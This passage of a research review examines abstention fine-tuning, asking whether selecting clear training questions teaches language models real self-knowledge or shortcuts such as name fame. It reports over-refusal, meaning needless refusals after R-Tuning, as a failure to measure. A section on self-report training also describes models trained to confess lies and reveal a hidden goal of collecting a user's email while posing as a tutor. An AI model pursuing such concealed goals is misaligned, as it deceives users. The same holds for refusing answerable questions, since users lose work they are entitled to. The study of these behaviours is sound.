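| All | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Clearest quarter | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Least clear quarter | 43.75% | 43.75% | 87.5% |

Out of 1,000 questions, 500 have conflicting cues. The clearest 250 contain about 31 of these, and the least clear 250 contain about 219.

Selection here removes most of the cases where the two cues, fame and retrieval, differ, without favouring either one. On the full set, a model that followed only one cue would match 75% of the labels, whichever cue it followed. On the clearest quarter, it would match 93.75%. A model trained on that quarter therefore gains less accuracy from using both cues, and it may rely on whichever is easier to learn, since networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

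Labels based on grading the model's actual answers would make questions with conflicting cues more useful, but they wouldn't bring back the ones the selector removed. If the labels depended only on m, each of these questions would be evidence for retrieval over fame, but a selector that ranked questions by |s| would still leave 31 of the 500.

The symmetry also depends on equal weights. Suppose the selector gives fame a weight of 0.8 and retrieval 0.6, roughly the ratio that the earlier calculation implies for ParaRel. Fame then contradicts the score on 20% of all questions, and retrieval on 30%. Among the clearest quarter of questions, these figures fall to about 2% and 12%. Weighting fame modestly more than retrieval therefore makes fame look like an almost perfect rule in the training data. Nobody has measured how GeoDe's probe weights the two.

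The idea that real borderline questions are the ones that separate the cues is an inference. The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from questions on which models disagree, which Ashuach and colleagues describe as lying in regions where models are more uncertain. But they didn't measure how far these questions lie from a boundary like GeoDe's, so they may not be the borderline ones. If one model names the obscure village's river in all ten sampled answers and another never does, the models disagree on the question, but it isn't borderline for either.

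The two-cue model does predict a large overlap. Suppose two language models share a question-side cue, each has its own model-side cue, and each answers correctly when its score is positive. If the cues are weighted so that the models agree on 80% of questions, they disagree on about 2% of the quarter of questions that is clearest for one model and about 41% of the quarter that is least clear for it. Researchers could check this by computing each question's distance from GeoDe's boundary and measuring how often the models disagree at each distance. A rate near 20% at every distance would mean that GeoDe removes the questions they disagree on no faster than any others.

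## The case that clear examples are enough

Selecting clear questions removes most of the cases where fame and retrieval conflict, but training may not need those cases. A language model may come out of pretraining with an internal signal of what it knows, and fine-tuning would then only have to connect that signal to the words "I don't know". Clear questions should work best for this because their signal is strongest and their labels contradict one another least.

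The argument has three premises:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model's state after reading a question already contains information about whether it can answer.
2. Fine-tuning on clear questions makes refusal depend on this information, and not on another cue that also separates the two groups.
3. The connection extends to borderline questions, so the model declines those it would probably get wrong.

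Someone who suspects a shortcut can accept that the signal exists and still doubt the rest.

### A signal that carries over to new facts

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for the signal in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, before any answer, and calculated

w = μ_right − μ_wrong,

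where μ_right is the average activation over questions the model then answered correctly, and μ_wrong the average over the others. A new question's position along w is its score. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on an OpenAI model's embedding of the question text, which contains no information from the model under test.

Both predictors learned from TriviaQA alone. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the six models.

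| Test questions | Question text | Model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, the text is the better predictor for five of the six models, but on the three new sets of factual questions, the activations predict better in 17 of 18 comparisons. Some of what the text predictor learned must therefore be specific to TriviaQA, while the activations contain something more general. It also takes few questions to find, since 160 gave a usable direction and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

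The more general signal could still be fame. A model's activations may well encode a city's familiarity better than a text embedding does, and familiar cities are the ones the model can place in the right country. The comparison also leaves out activations from other models, which Ashuach and colleagues found to predict a model's success on factual questions almost as well as its own activations do. The two predictors also use different methods. Logistic regression can fit the peculiarities of TriviaQA more closely than a difference of averages can, which improves its predictions there but makes them worse on other data.

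Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being told to. The questions that drew this reply lay at the low end of the direction, below those the models answered incorrectly. This suggests that the direction's connection to refusal partly exists before any abstention fine-tuning. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong when calculating w, which may have produced some of the effect.

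### How training picks a cue

Suppose that fine-tuning only adjusts a linear readout w of the activations x, starting from zero, with equal numbers of known questions (y = +1) and unknown ones (y = −1). The loss is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), and the first gradient step of size η changes w by

(η/4)(μ_known − μ_unknown).

This is the same kind of difference that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues calculated, so training should learn the signal almost immediately. But the difference includes every cue that separates the two groups. If fame and retrieval separate them equally well, but the model represents fame on a scale three times as large, the first training step gives fame three times the weight. That weight multiplies values that are also three times as large, so fame has nine times the influence on the output. Selecting clear questions increases the difference between the groups on both cues but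 doesn't change this ratio, provided the selector treats the two cues alike.

Real fine-tuning changes many layers, so only experiments can show which cue it uses. An early one comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model can't easily learn each unfamiliar fact during fine-tuning, so it lowers its loss by learning one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions:

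P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum is over the unfamiliar training examples and sᵢ is the target for example i. If every target is "I don't know", this guess is always right and its loss is zero. If each question has a different answer as its target, the best blind guess is a plausible answer, which is usually a hallucination.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA in three ways. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting how many of the original model's 12 answers to it were wrong.

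| Training targets | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| Reference answer for every question | more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | more refusals |
| As many "I don't know" targets, but not tied to unfamiliarity | refusals don't depend on familiarity |

The last two models were trained on "I don't know" equally often, so the second model hadn't just become more likely to refuse in general. In a multiple-choice version, the target answers for unfamiliar questions were always B or C, and the model shifted towards B and C on unfamiliar test questions. Training can evidently teach a model to give an arbitrary response to unfamiliar questions, as the linking argument requires.

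But Kang and colleagues took their test questions from the same source as their training questions, where unfamiliar facts often involve rare names. A model that had learned to react to rare names would produce the same pattern.

Ferrando and colleagues used a direction to control refusals, which is still the best causal evidence that training reuses existing signals. But that direction tracks recognition of a name rather than knowledge of a particular fact.

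### Honesty after ordinary fine-tuning

If knowledge and its expression are separate, training should be able to damage one without damaging the other. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much worse at declining false-premise questions. Much of the lost behaviour returned after only 60 gradient steps of refusal training. Linear probes trained on the original model's activations could also still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model. They concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express its self-knowledge, not the self-knowledge itself.

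They then repaired the model without retraining it. They estimated how much each neuron matters for honesty (h) and for the new task (t) from the squared gradients on 128 examples of each, and ranked the neurons by h · log(h/t). They reset the top half of the neurons to their values from before fine-tuning in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had changed the high-ranking neurons most. They then applied a small correction so that the reset neurons worked with the unchanged ones. The procedure changes 20% of the parameters.

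Shi and colleagues report recovering 33.25% of the lost honesty. Across five benchmarks, the average F1 for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 52.0 to 72.8 in the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, and from 57.2 to 73.0 in one fine-tuned on medical questions. These are gains of 40% and 28% over the damaged models' scores, so the 33.25% may be an average relative gain rather than the share of the lost honesty that was recovered.

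F1 also fails to show some over-refusal. On FalseQA, the HotpotQA model's F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3, but the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, a model that refused everything would get an F1 of 66.7. On the other four benchmarks the gap grew, for example from 13.8 to 35.8 points on questions about non-existent concepts, so the repair did restore some of the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

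The experiments show that some distinction survives fine-tuning and can easily be reconnected to refusal, but they show less clearly what that distinction is. The benchmarks test false premises, invented concepts and questions with no known answer, all of which a reader might recognise without knowing anything about Llama. A distinction between familiar and strange names would probably survive fine-tuning in the same way.

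### Learning confidence from agreement

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, come closer to testing knowledge of facts. Their method, EliCal, separates learning to express confidence from learning how far to trust it:

1. The model answers each of 567,647 questions 20 times. A small set of added parameters learns to predict, from the question alone, what share of these replies agree with the model's standard reply. This needs no reference answers.
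2. The same parameters train on 1,000 further labels, now predicting what share of the replies are correct.

The questions come from HonestyBench, a collection of ten factual datasets that Ni and colleagues assembled. Five supply the training questions, and the other five are used only for testing. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | ParaRel | Average, training datasets | Average, other datasets |
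|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 replies | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Training on agreement only | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Training on 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| EliCal, agreement and 1,000 labels | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Training on all correctness labels | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal reaches 98% of the average AUROC that all 567,647 labels give on the training datasets, or 95% measured from the chance level of 0.5. Learning to predict agreement prepares the model to learn about correctness. Even when both methods used every label, EliCal also did better than correctness-only training on MMLU, whose multiple-choice format is absent from the training data. A shortcut tied to the training datasets wouldn't easily explain that advantage.

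Agreement alone fails on 2Wiki, where a question requires combining several facts, and is weak on ParaRel. The 1,000 correctness labels raise the AUROC on 2Wiki from 0.54 to 0.82, so they do more than rescale an existing signal. They may teach the model which kinds of question it consistently gets wrong, which would be question-side information. On ParaRel, Seo and colleagues' small text encoder predicted which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.826. EliCal with 1,000 labels reaches 0.789 for the same model, though the test questions and grading differ.

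EliCal also casts doubt on the need for clean examples. When Ni and colleagues sampled two replies per question instead of 20, agreement between replies became a much noisier predictor of correctness, with its AUROC falling from 0.74 to 0.68. Models trained to predict agreement scored 0.71 in both cases, because the noise mostly averages out across half a million questions. But EliCal keeps the borderline questions and gives them intermediate targets, so its success doesn't show that clear questions are enough.

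### From easy problems to hard ones

Another line of research trains models on easy problems and tests them on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured success by

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none. If hard examples raise accuracy from 50% to 60% and easy ones raise it to 58%, the score is 80%.

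With up to ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama 2 70B scored between 70% and 100% on six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Hase and colleagues suggested that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They also found that cleaner labels helped. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy science and mathematics questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

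The benefit declined as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, the score was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated how difficult questions are for language models, using records from more than 4,000 models per dataset and the formula

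P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty. They divided six datasets into ten levels each and fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Improvements were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, sometimes until the fine-tuned model did worse than the original.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that this problem went unnoticed because human difficulty ratings hardly correlate with what models find difficult. That can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues got similar results with a model-based measure. The choice of models may also matter, since Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model, while Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones, which may have had less hidden ability left to bring out. Some of the difficulty levels were also small, with only 117 questions each in the ARC science set.

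The training method matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler graph problems improved on more complex ones with every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the method R-Tuning and GeoDe use.

Even perfect transfer from easy to hard problems wouldn't show that a model can judge its borderline knowledge. A college physics question has the same right answer for every model, and training on easy physics questions teaches a model to give right answers. In abstention fine-tuning, the right response depends on how reliably the model being trained can answer the question. A physics question it always gets wrong is also an easy example, because the target is clearly "I don't know". Borderline questions lie between those the model reliably gets right and those it reliably gets wrong, so it has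 to interpolate. That may be easier than extrapolating to harder problems, but the clear examples don't show where the model should switch from answering to declining.

### Where to draw the line

Suppose the training set includes only questions that the model gets right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. The model could fit these data perfectly by answering whenever its success rate is above 30%, or only when it is above 70%. If success rates on the borderline questions are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, a model with the 30% cut-off answers three quarters of them and gets 60% of those right. With the 70% cut-off, it answers only a quarter but gets 80% of those right.

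Developers can set the cut-off directly through reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. With these rewards, answering scores better than refusing on average only when the chance of being right is above 60%. A developer who trains on clear questions could get a similar result by adjusting the cut-off afterwards on a small set of borderline questions. So the missing cut-off is a manageable problem if the model's refusals already depend on how likely it is to be right. If they depend on fame instead, moving the cut-off only changes how famous a name must be before the model answers.

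In one experiment, the connection seems to extend to borderline questions. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), Llama 3.2-3B learned to add an "I don't know" marker after its answer. The training data had the marker only on questions the original model had missed in all five attempts. On new questions, the fine-tuned model used the marker less often as the original model's success rate rose.

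That pattern need not involve any extrapolation, because the training set included borderline questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model misses all five with probability (1 − p)⁵:

| Success rate (p) | Share of questions with the marker |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1% |

A model that reproduced these frequencies would show the same steady decline. The marker could also depend on the answer the model has already generated, which isn't possible when "I don't know" replaces the answer. Repeating the experiment without any borderline training questions would better test the linking argument.

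The same work describes a way to emphasise questions the model clearly knows without discarding the others. It gives each question a weight of (5k + 1)/6, where k is the share of the model's five attempts that were right, so a question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it always misses. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, this weighting cut the share of correct answers with a needless marker from 22.3% under equal weights to 11.4%.

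GeoDe's own results are hard to reconcile with the linking argument. If fine-tuning only had to connect an existing signal to a phrase, the 4,850 clearest questions should be plenty, yet Qwen did much worse with them than with 19,400. Fine-tuning a whole model probably needs more examples than the 160 that were enough to find a direction in the activations. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from narrow datasets were often unrelated to each other and sometimes failed on other datasets, while those learned from TriviaQA's varied questions transferred best. That fits the suspicion that the clearest questions are too similar.

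### Separating a link from a shortcut

The model may have learned to say "I don't know" when retrieval fails or when a name is rare. High scores on new TriviaQA questions fit both explanations, as do refusals that increase with unfamiliarity. Rapid learning also fits both, because a model could learn either association just as quickly. Probes that still work after fine-tuning don't distinguish the two either, since fine-tuning can leave any feature of the question intact.

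A more useful experiment would fine-tune two different models on the same clear questions, using only questions with the same label for both. The training data would then contain no information about how the models differ. If each model later declined the questions that it alone can't answer, the difference in behavior would have to come from the models' own states. If both had learned the same shortcut based on features of the questions, they would mostly decline the same ones.

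This still wouldn't separate knowledge of a fact from familiarity with a name, because models also differ in which names they have seen. To do that, researchers could invent 1,000 people and teach a model each person's birthplace but not their occupation. They would then do abstention fine-tuning on clear questions about other people, and ask the model for both facts about the invented people.

| What refusal depends on | Birthplace, which the model learned | Occupation, which it never learned |
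|---|---|---|
| Whether the model can retrieve the fact | answers | declines |
| Whether the model recognises the name | answers | makes one up |
| Whether the name looks obscure to any reader | declines | declines |

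## Results on new datasets and other kinds of unanswerable question

Researchers usually fine-tune a model on one set of questions and score it on another, which takes less preparation than inventing 1,000 people and teaching the model about them. A model that does well on the second set has learned more than the peculiarities of its training set. But the two sets usually differ in several ways, so a good score could come from any of several cues.

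### Four changes in one test

The new questions may be harder or cover topics absent from training, or the original model may be able to answer a larger or smaller share of them. They may also be unanswerable for a different reason, such as a false premise, missing information or a lack of agreement. The table shows how each change would probably affect three rules a model could have learned.

| Change | Decline certain topics | Decline obscure names | Decline when retrieval fails |
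|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | fails | usually still works | still works |
| Different share of known questions | same ranking, but the cut-off may be wrong | same ranking, but the cut-off may be wrong | same ranking, but the cut-off may be wrong |
| Harder questions | fails if the topics stay the same | fails on little-known details of famous subjects | works for single facts, less clearly for several combined |
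| Different reason for having no answer | fails | works for invented names | works only if the model retrieves nothing |

The share of known questions can change a score even when the model's judgement stays the same. A model that correctly answers 80% of known questions and declines 80% of unknown ones has a combined F1 of 80 if half the questions are known, but 51 if only 7% are known, as for Llama on SimpleQA.

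The last row matters most for self-knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. A model can't work out the dose without the weight, however much it knows about prednisone. It can notice that the weight is missing by reading the question carefully, but not by checking whether it can retrieve a fact.

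### From ParaRel to trivia and science

An and Xu trained on ParaRel and tested on three other datasets, using a reward that needs no single label for each question. The model gives ten replies, each an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and a smaller language model groups the answers by meaning. A reply earns a point for ending in "sure" if its group has at least five members, or for ending in "unsure" if its group has fewer. Correct answers and correct formatting add to the reward.

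Suppose six replies place Lion Air's headquarters in Jakarta and the other four name four different cities. The six earn the point for "sure", and the other four earn it for "unsure". R-Tuning-01 would discard this question, but here all ten replies contribute to training.

These are the combined F1 scores, with "unsure" counted as abstaining. The two semantic-entropy rows use the same training data, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

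| Model and method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama3-8B, semantic entropy, fine-tuning | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama3-8B, semantic entropy, reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama3-8B, per-answer reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy, fine-tuning | 76.5 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
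| Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy, reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, per-answer reward | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

R-Tuning does best on ParaRel but loses about 30 points on TriviaQA. A topic shortcut would be expected to cause such a drop, since Llama's success on ParaRel depends heavily on the domain. Most of the loss comes from needless refusals. Llama originally answered 68.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 26.3% after R-Tuning. Its abstaining F1 was 51.5, compared with 48.0 for refusing every question.

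The per-answer reward transfers much better, but keeping uncertain questions can't be the whole reason, because R-Tuning and the semantic-entropy method also keep them and transfer badly after ordinary fine-tuning. On the three new datasets, switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning adds 15.8 points on average, and the per-answer reward adds another 7.9. With the per-answer reward, the model also judges an answer it has already written, whereas a model trained with R-Tuning has to decide before answering. None of these methods discards borderline questions, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of discarding them. GeoDe's transfer scores come from training on TriviaQA and aren't directly comparable.

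### Choosing which answers to show

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left the answering model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. This selector decides which answers to show at test time, whereas GeoDe's chooses training examples.

The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added parameters, learned from all 8,000 answers to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Terven and colleagues used 500 other questions to convert its scores into probabilities that an answer is correct. The system shows an answer if this probability exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise replies "IDK".

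They scored the system with a utility rule:

- a correct answer earns 1 − τ
- a wrong answer earns −τ
- an abstention earns 0.

An answer with probability p of being right scores p − τ on average, so answering raises the expected score only if p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 and a wrong one subtracts 0.85. Suppose a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 18 right. It scores 18 × 0.15 − 2 × 0.85 = 1.0 point, or 0.01 per question. With 16 right, it scores −1.0 point even though 80% of its answers are correct, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by answering none.

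The baseline asks the original model whether its answer is true and converts the reply into a probability in the same way. Averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The results at each threshold are more informative than these averages.

| Dataset and threshold | Baseline: answered | Baseline: errors | Baseline: utility | Selector: answered | Selector: errors | Selector: utility |
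|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.048 | 41% | 16.2% | 0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.000 | 20.9% | 11.3% | 0.008 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

Nearly all the extra answers come from the 0.85 threshold, where the baseline answered only 2 of 2,000 questions. At 0.65 both systems answered about the same number, and the selector made fewer errors. The result at 0.65 is better evidence for the selector, because a looser cut-off can't explain it.

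On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents, the selector's average utility was −0.012, slightly below the 0 that always abstaining would have scored. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the baseline and 0.852 for the selector on TriviaQA. Its probabilities were too high. At the 0.65 threshold, it gave every answer shown more than a 65% chance of being right, but only 54% were right.

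A lower share of correct answers could cause this by itself. Suppose right answers get a certain score four times as often as wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, an answer with that score has an 80% chance of being right. If only a quarter are right, the chance is

(4 × 0.25) / (4 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 57%.

The ranking is as good as before, but the threshold is now wrong. A small set of graded questions from the new source could correct it.

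Grading errors also explain some of the loss. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording didn't match. With these corrections, the selector's utility on NQ-Open rises to −0.004, and its interval includes zero. They left the other grades unchanged, so the true utility could be higher.

They also tried to train Qwen3-14B itself to abstain, using reinforcement learning with the same utility rule. The results varied too much across three runs to show which changes helped. One difficulty is that this training compares replies to the same question, so if all the sampled replies are answers, raising τ lowers every reward equally and the model learns nothing about caution.

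### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench, the set of 20 datasets compiled by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers six situations in which a model should abstain.

| Situation | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | nobody knows, or there is no agreed answer | when AI will take over the world |
| False premise | the question assumes something untrue | software developed by Edison |
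| Stale | the answer may have changed since training | the winner of the latest election |
| Subjective | it depends on personal views | the best city to live in |
| Underspecified context | a needed detail is missing | the dog's dose |
| Underspecified intent | the question could mean several things | who the prime minister is, with no country named |

Only the stale questions in AbstentionBench clearly depend on which model is being tested, because models' training data end on different dates. As with SelfAware, a careful reader could recognise most of the others as unanswerable, so a high score isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

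Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters abstained on nearly the same share of unanswerable questions, on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they came from. The training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions. When one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers.

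Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but a later study found similar results. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Unlike the ordinary versions, the reasoning versions abstained correctly less often than they answered correctly. They also abstained less reliably than 83 human participants, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing. They usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but then continued reasoning.

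Tsvilodub and colleagues then rewarded models for stopping at that point. If the reasoning has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward falls by 0.5 × (n − k)/n. On average across four models, this raised correct abstention by 17.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the training transfers to questions from a new source.

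### One problem about a payphone

The clearest case for training on very few examples comes from Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*. They trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single arithmetic problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. The model learns from a frozen copy of itself whose prompt includes an instruction to abstain if a question is unanswerable. At each token of the model's own reply, training reduces

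Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability from the copy. No reference answer or label is needed. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science:

| Training | Unanswerable: abstains | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
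| None, but with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Payphone problem, rate missing | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone problem, rate included | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

Training on the same problem with the rate restored taught the model nothing about abstaining. This rules out the possibility that any ten training steps would have helped. However, the result partly follows from the method, because the model and its copy hardly differ on an answerable problem.

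The model could already detect the missing premise before fine-tuning. A probe trained at that stage separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.957, and the same probe scored 0.955 after fine-tuning. But when the model's reasoning had identified the problem, it still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of cases before fine-tuning, compared with only 4.5% afterwards. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar gap between detecting a problem and declining to answer for impossible questions about mathematics and code, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found one in reasoning models.

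This is good evidence that a few clear examples can teach a model to refuse in response to a signal it already has. But the signal here is that a question lacks information, which any careful reader could notice. The result doesn't show that one training example about an obscure birthplace could teach a model to recognise which birthplaces it knows. Li and Gu also report that longer training increased needless refusals on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a missing premise.

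Luo and colleagues rewrote replies as refusals and found that different kinds of unanswerable question don't all respond to the same training. The best reply also depends on the kind of question. When a question is missing a premise, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking for the detail, or giving an answer that depends on it, above a plain refusal. A model trained only to say "I don't know" wouldn't ask the dog owner what the dog weighs.

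### From hard mathematics to unanswerable questions

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead trained on mathematics problems that all have answers and tested on AbstentionBench. They kept hard and borderline problems. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored c, and a wrong answer scored 0.

Maximising the average reward sometimes produced a model that always abstained. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised

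(1 − c) ln P(correct) + c ln(1 − P(wrong)).

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so giving up completely is never a good solution. Each training prompt also included an instruction on how cautious to be, with a matching value of c. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the most cautious setting of the 4-billion-parameter model cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, and correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

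On AbstentionBench, the same model's average abstaining F1 was 0.472 with a fairly optimistic prompt and 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590. This suggests that learning to admit when it can't solve a problem helps the model somewhat in recognizing questions that have no answer, but a greater willingness to refuse could explain much of the apparent transfer. If half the questions in each dataset were unanswerable, a model that refused everything would score 0.667.

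### The same question with and without its answer

Paired questions can measure a model's willingness to refuse separately from its ability to tell when it should. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had one version that included the correct answer and another that replaced it with a wrong one. Both versions included an option to abstain. The last column of the table, calculated from their published scores, gives each model's accuracy on the questions it answered when the correct option was present.

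| Model | Abstains, correct option present | Abstains, correct option removed | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Astra abstained on 74.1% of questions when the correct option was removed, only 11.1 points more than when it was present (first column). The average rise across eight models was 5.05 points. Wilcox and colleagues call abstaining when the correct option is present "false abstention". That label is fair for a test of whether a model notices the missing option, but not for a test of self-knowledge. Astra was right 92% of the time when it did answer, so many of its abstentions may have been on questions it would have got wrong.

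Astra was much worse at noticing when the correct option had been removed. It picked that option on about 34% of the questions when it was available. If it had abstained whenever that option was missing, its abstention rate would have risen from 63% to about 97%. Knowing when to abstain and recognizing that every option is wrong seem to be separate skills. The questions came from an automated process that no Arctic expert checked, so some of the "correct" options may be wrong.

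### Admitting ignorance and admitting a lie

"Honesty" can also mean admitting to a false statement. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied this in 2026 with self-report fine-tuning on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each training conversation, the model answers a factual question, truthfully or falsely, and a user then asks whether it lied. The training target is a truthful reply to the second question.

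One experiment compared two sources of false answers to the same questions. One version used false answers that GPT-4.1 never gave, and the other used GPT-4.1's own mistakes. All the questions were borderline, meaning that GPT-4.1 answered each one correctly in between 40% and 80% of ten samples.

| Test | Supplied errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to facts the original model knew | 48% | 11% |
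| Confessions to false answers minus confessions to true ones, when told to conceal mistakes | 48 points | 5 points |

The original model scored 9% on the first test, so training on its own errors did little harm to its factual answers. Training on supplied errors did a lot of harm, presumably because it taught the model to state falsehoods. But only the model trained on supplied errors reliably confessed under pressure. It was also far better at revealing a hidden goal, such as getting a user's email address while posing as a tutor.

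Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on errors the model made often gave nearly the same result as training on errors it made rarely. This counts against the idea that the model believes its own mistakes and so learns little when they are called lies. The team tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with one run of each version.

These tests can't replace tests of abstention, because a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Declining a question about the river in an obscure village requires a model to detect that it lacks a fact, while admitting that it was told to collect email addresses only requires it to report an instruction in its prompt. The result does suggest that training on a model's own states can protect its knowledge without producing honesty in new situations.

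### When the cue is fame

Transfer between sets of trivia questions is even weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could do well on all of them by declining to answer questions about obscure names.

Suppose a new dataset has 400 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. The original model can correctly answer 80% of the famous half and 20% of the obscure half. One fine-tuned model answers every question about a famous subject and no others. Another answers mostly when it can retrieve the answer. It responds to 80% of the questions the original model can answer correctly and 20% of the rest, whether the subject is famous or obscure.

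| Questions | Answered by the fame model | Answered by the retrieval model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, known (160) | 160 | 128 |
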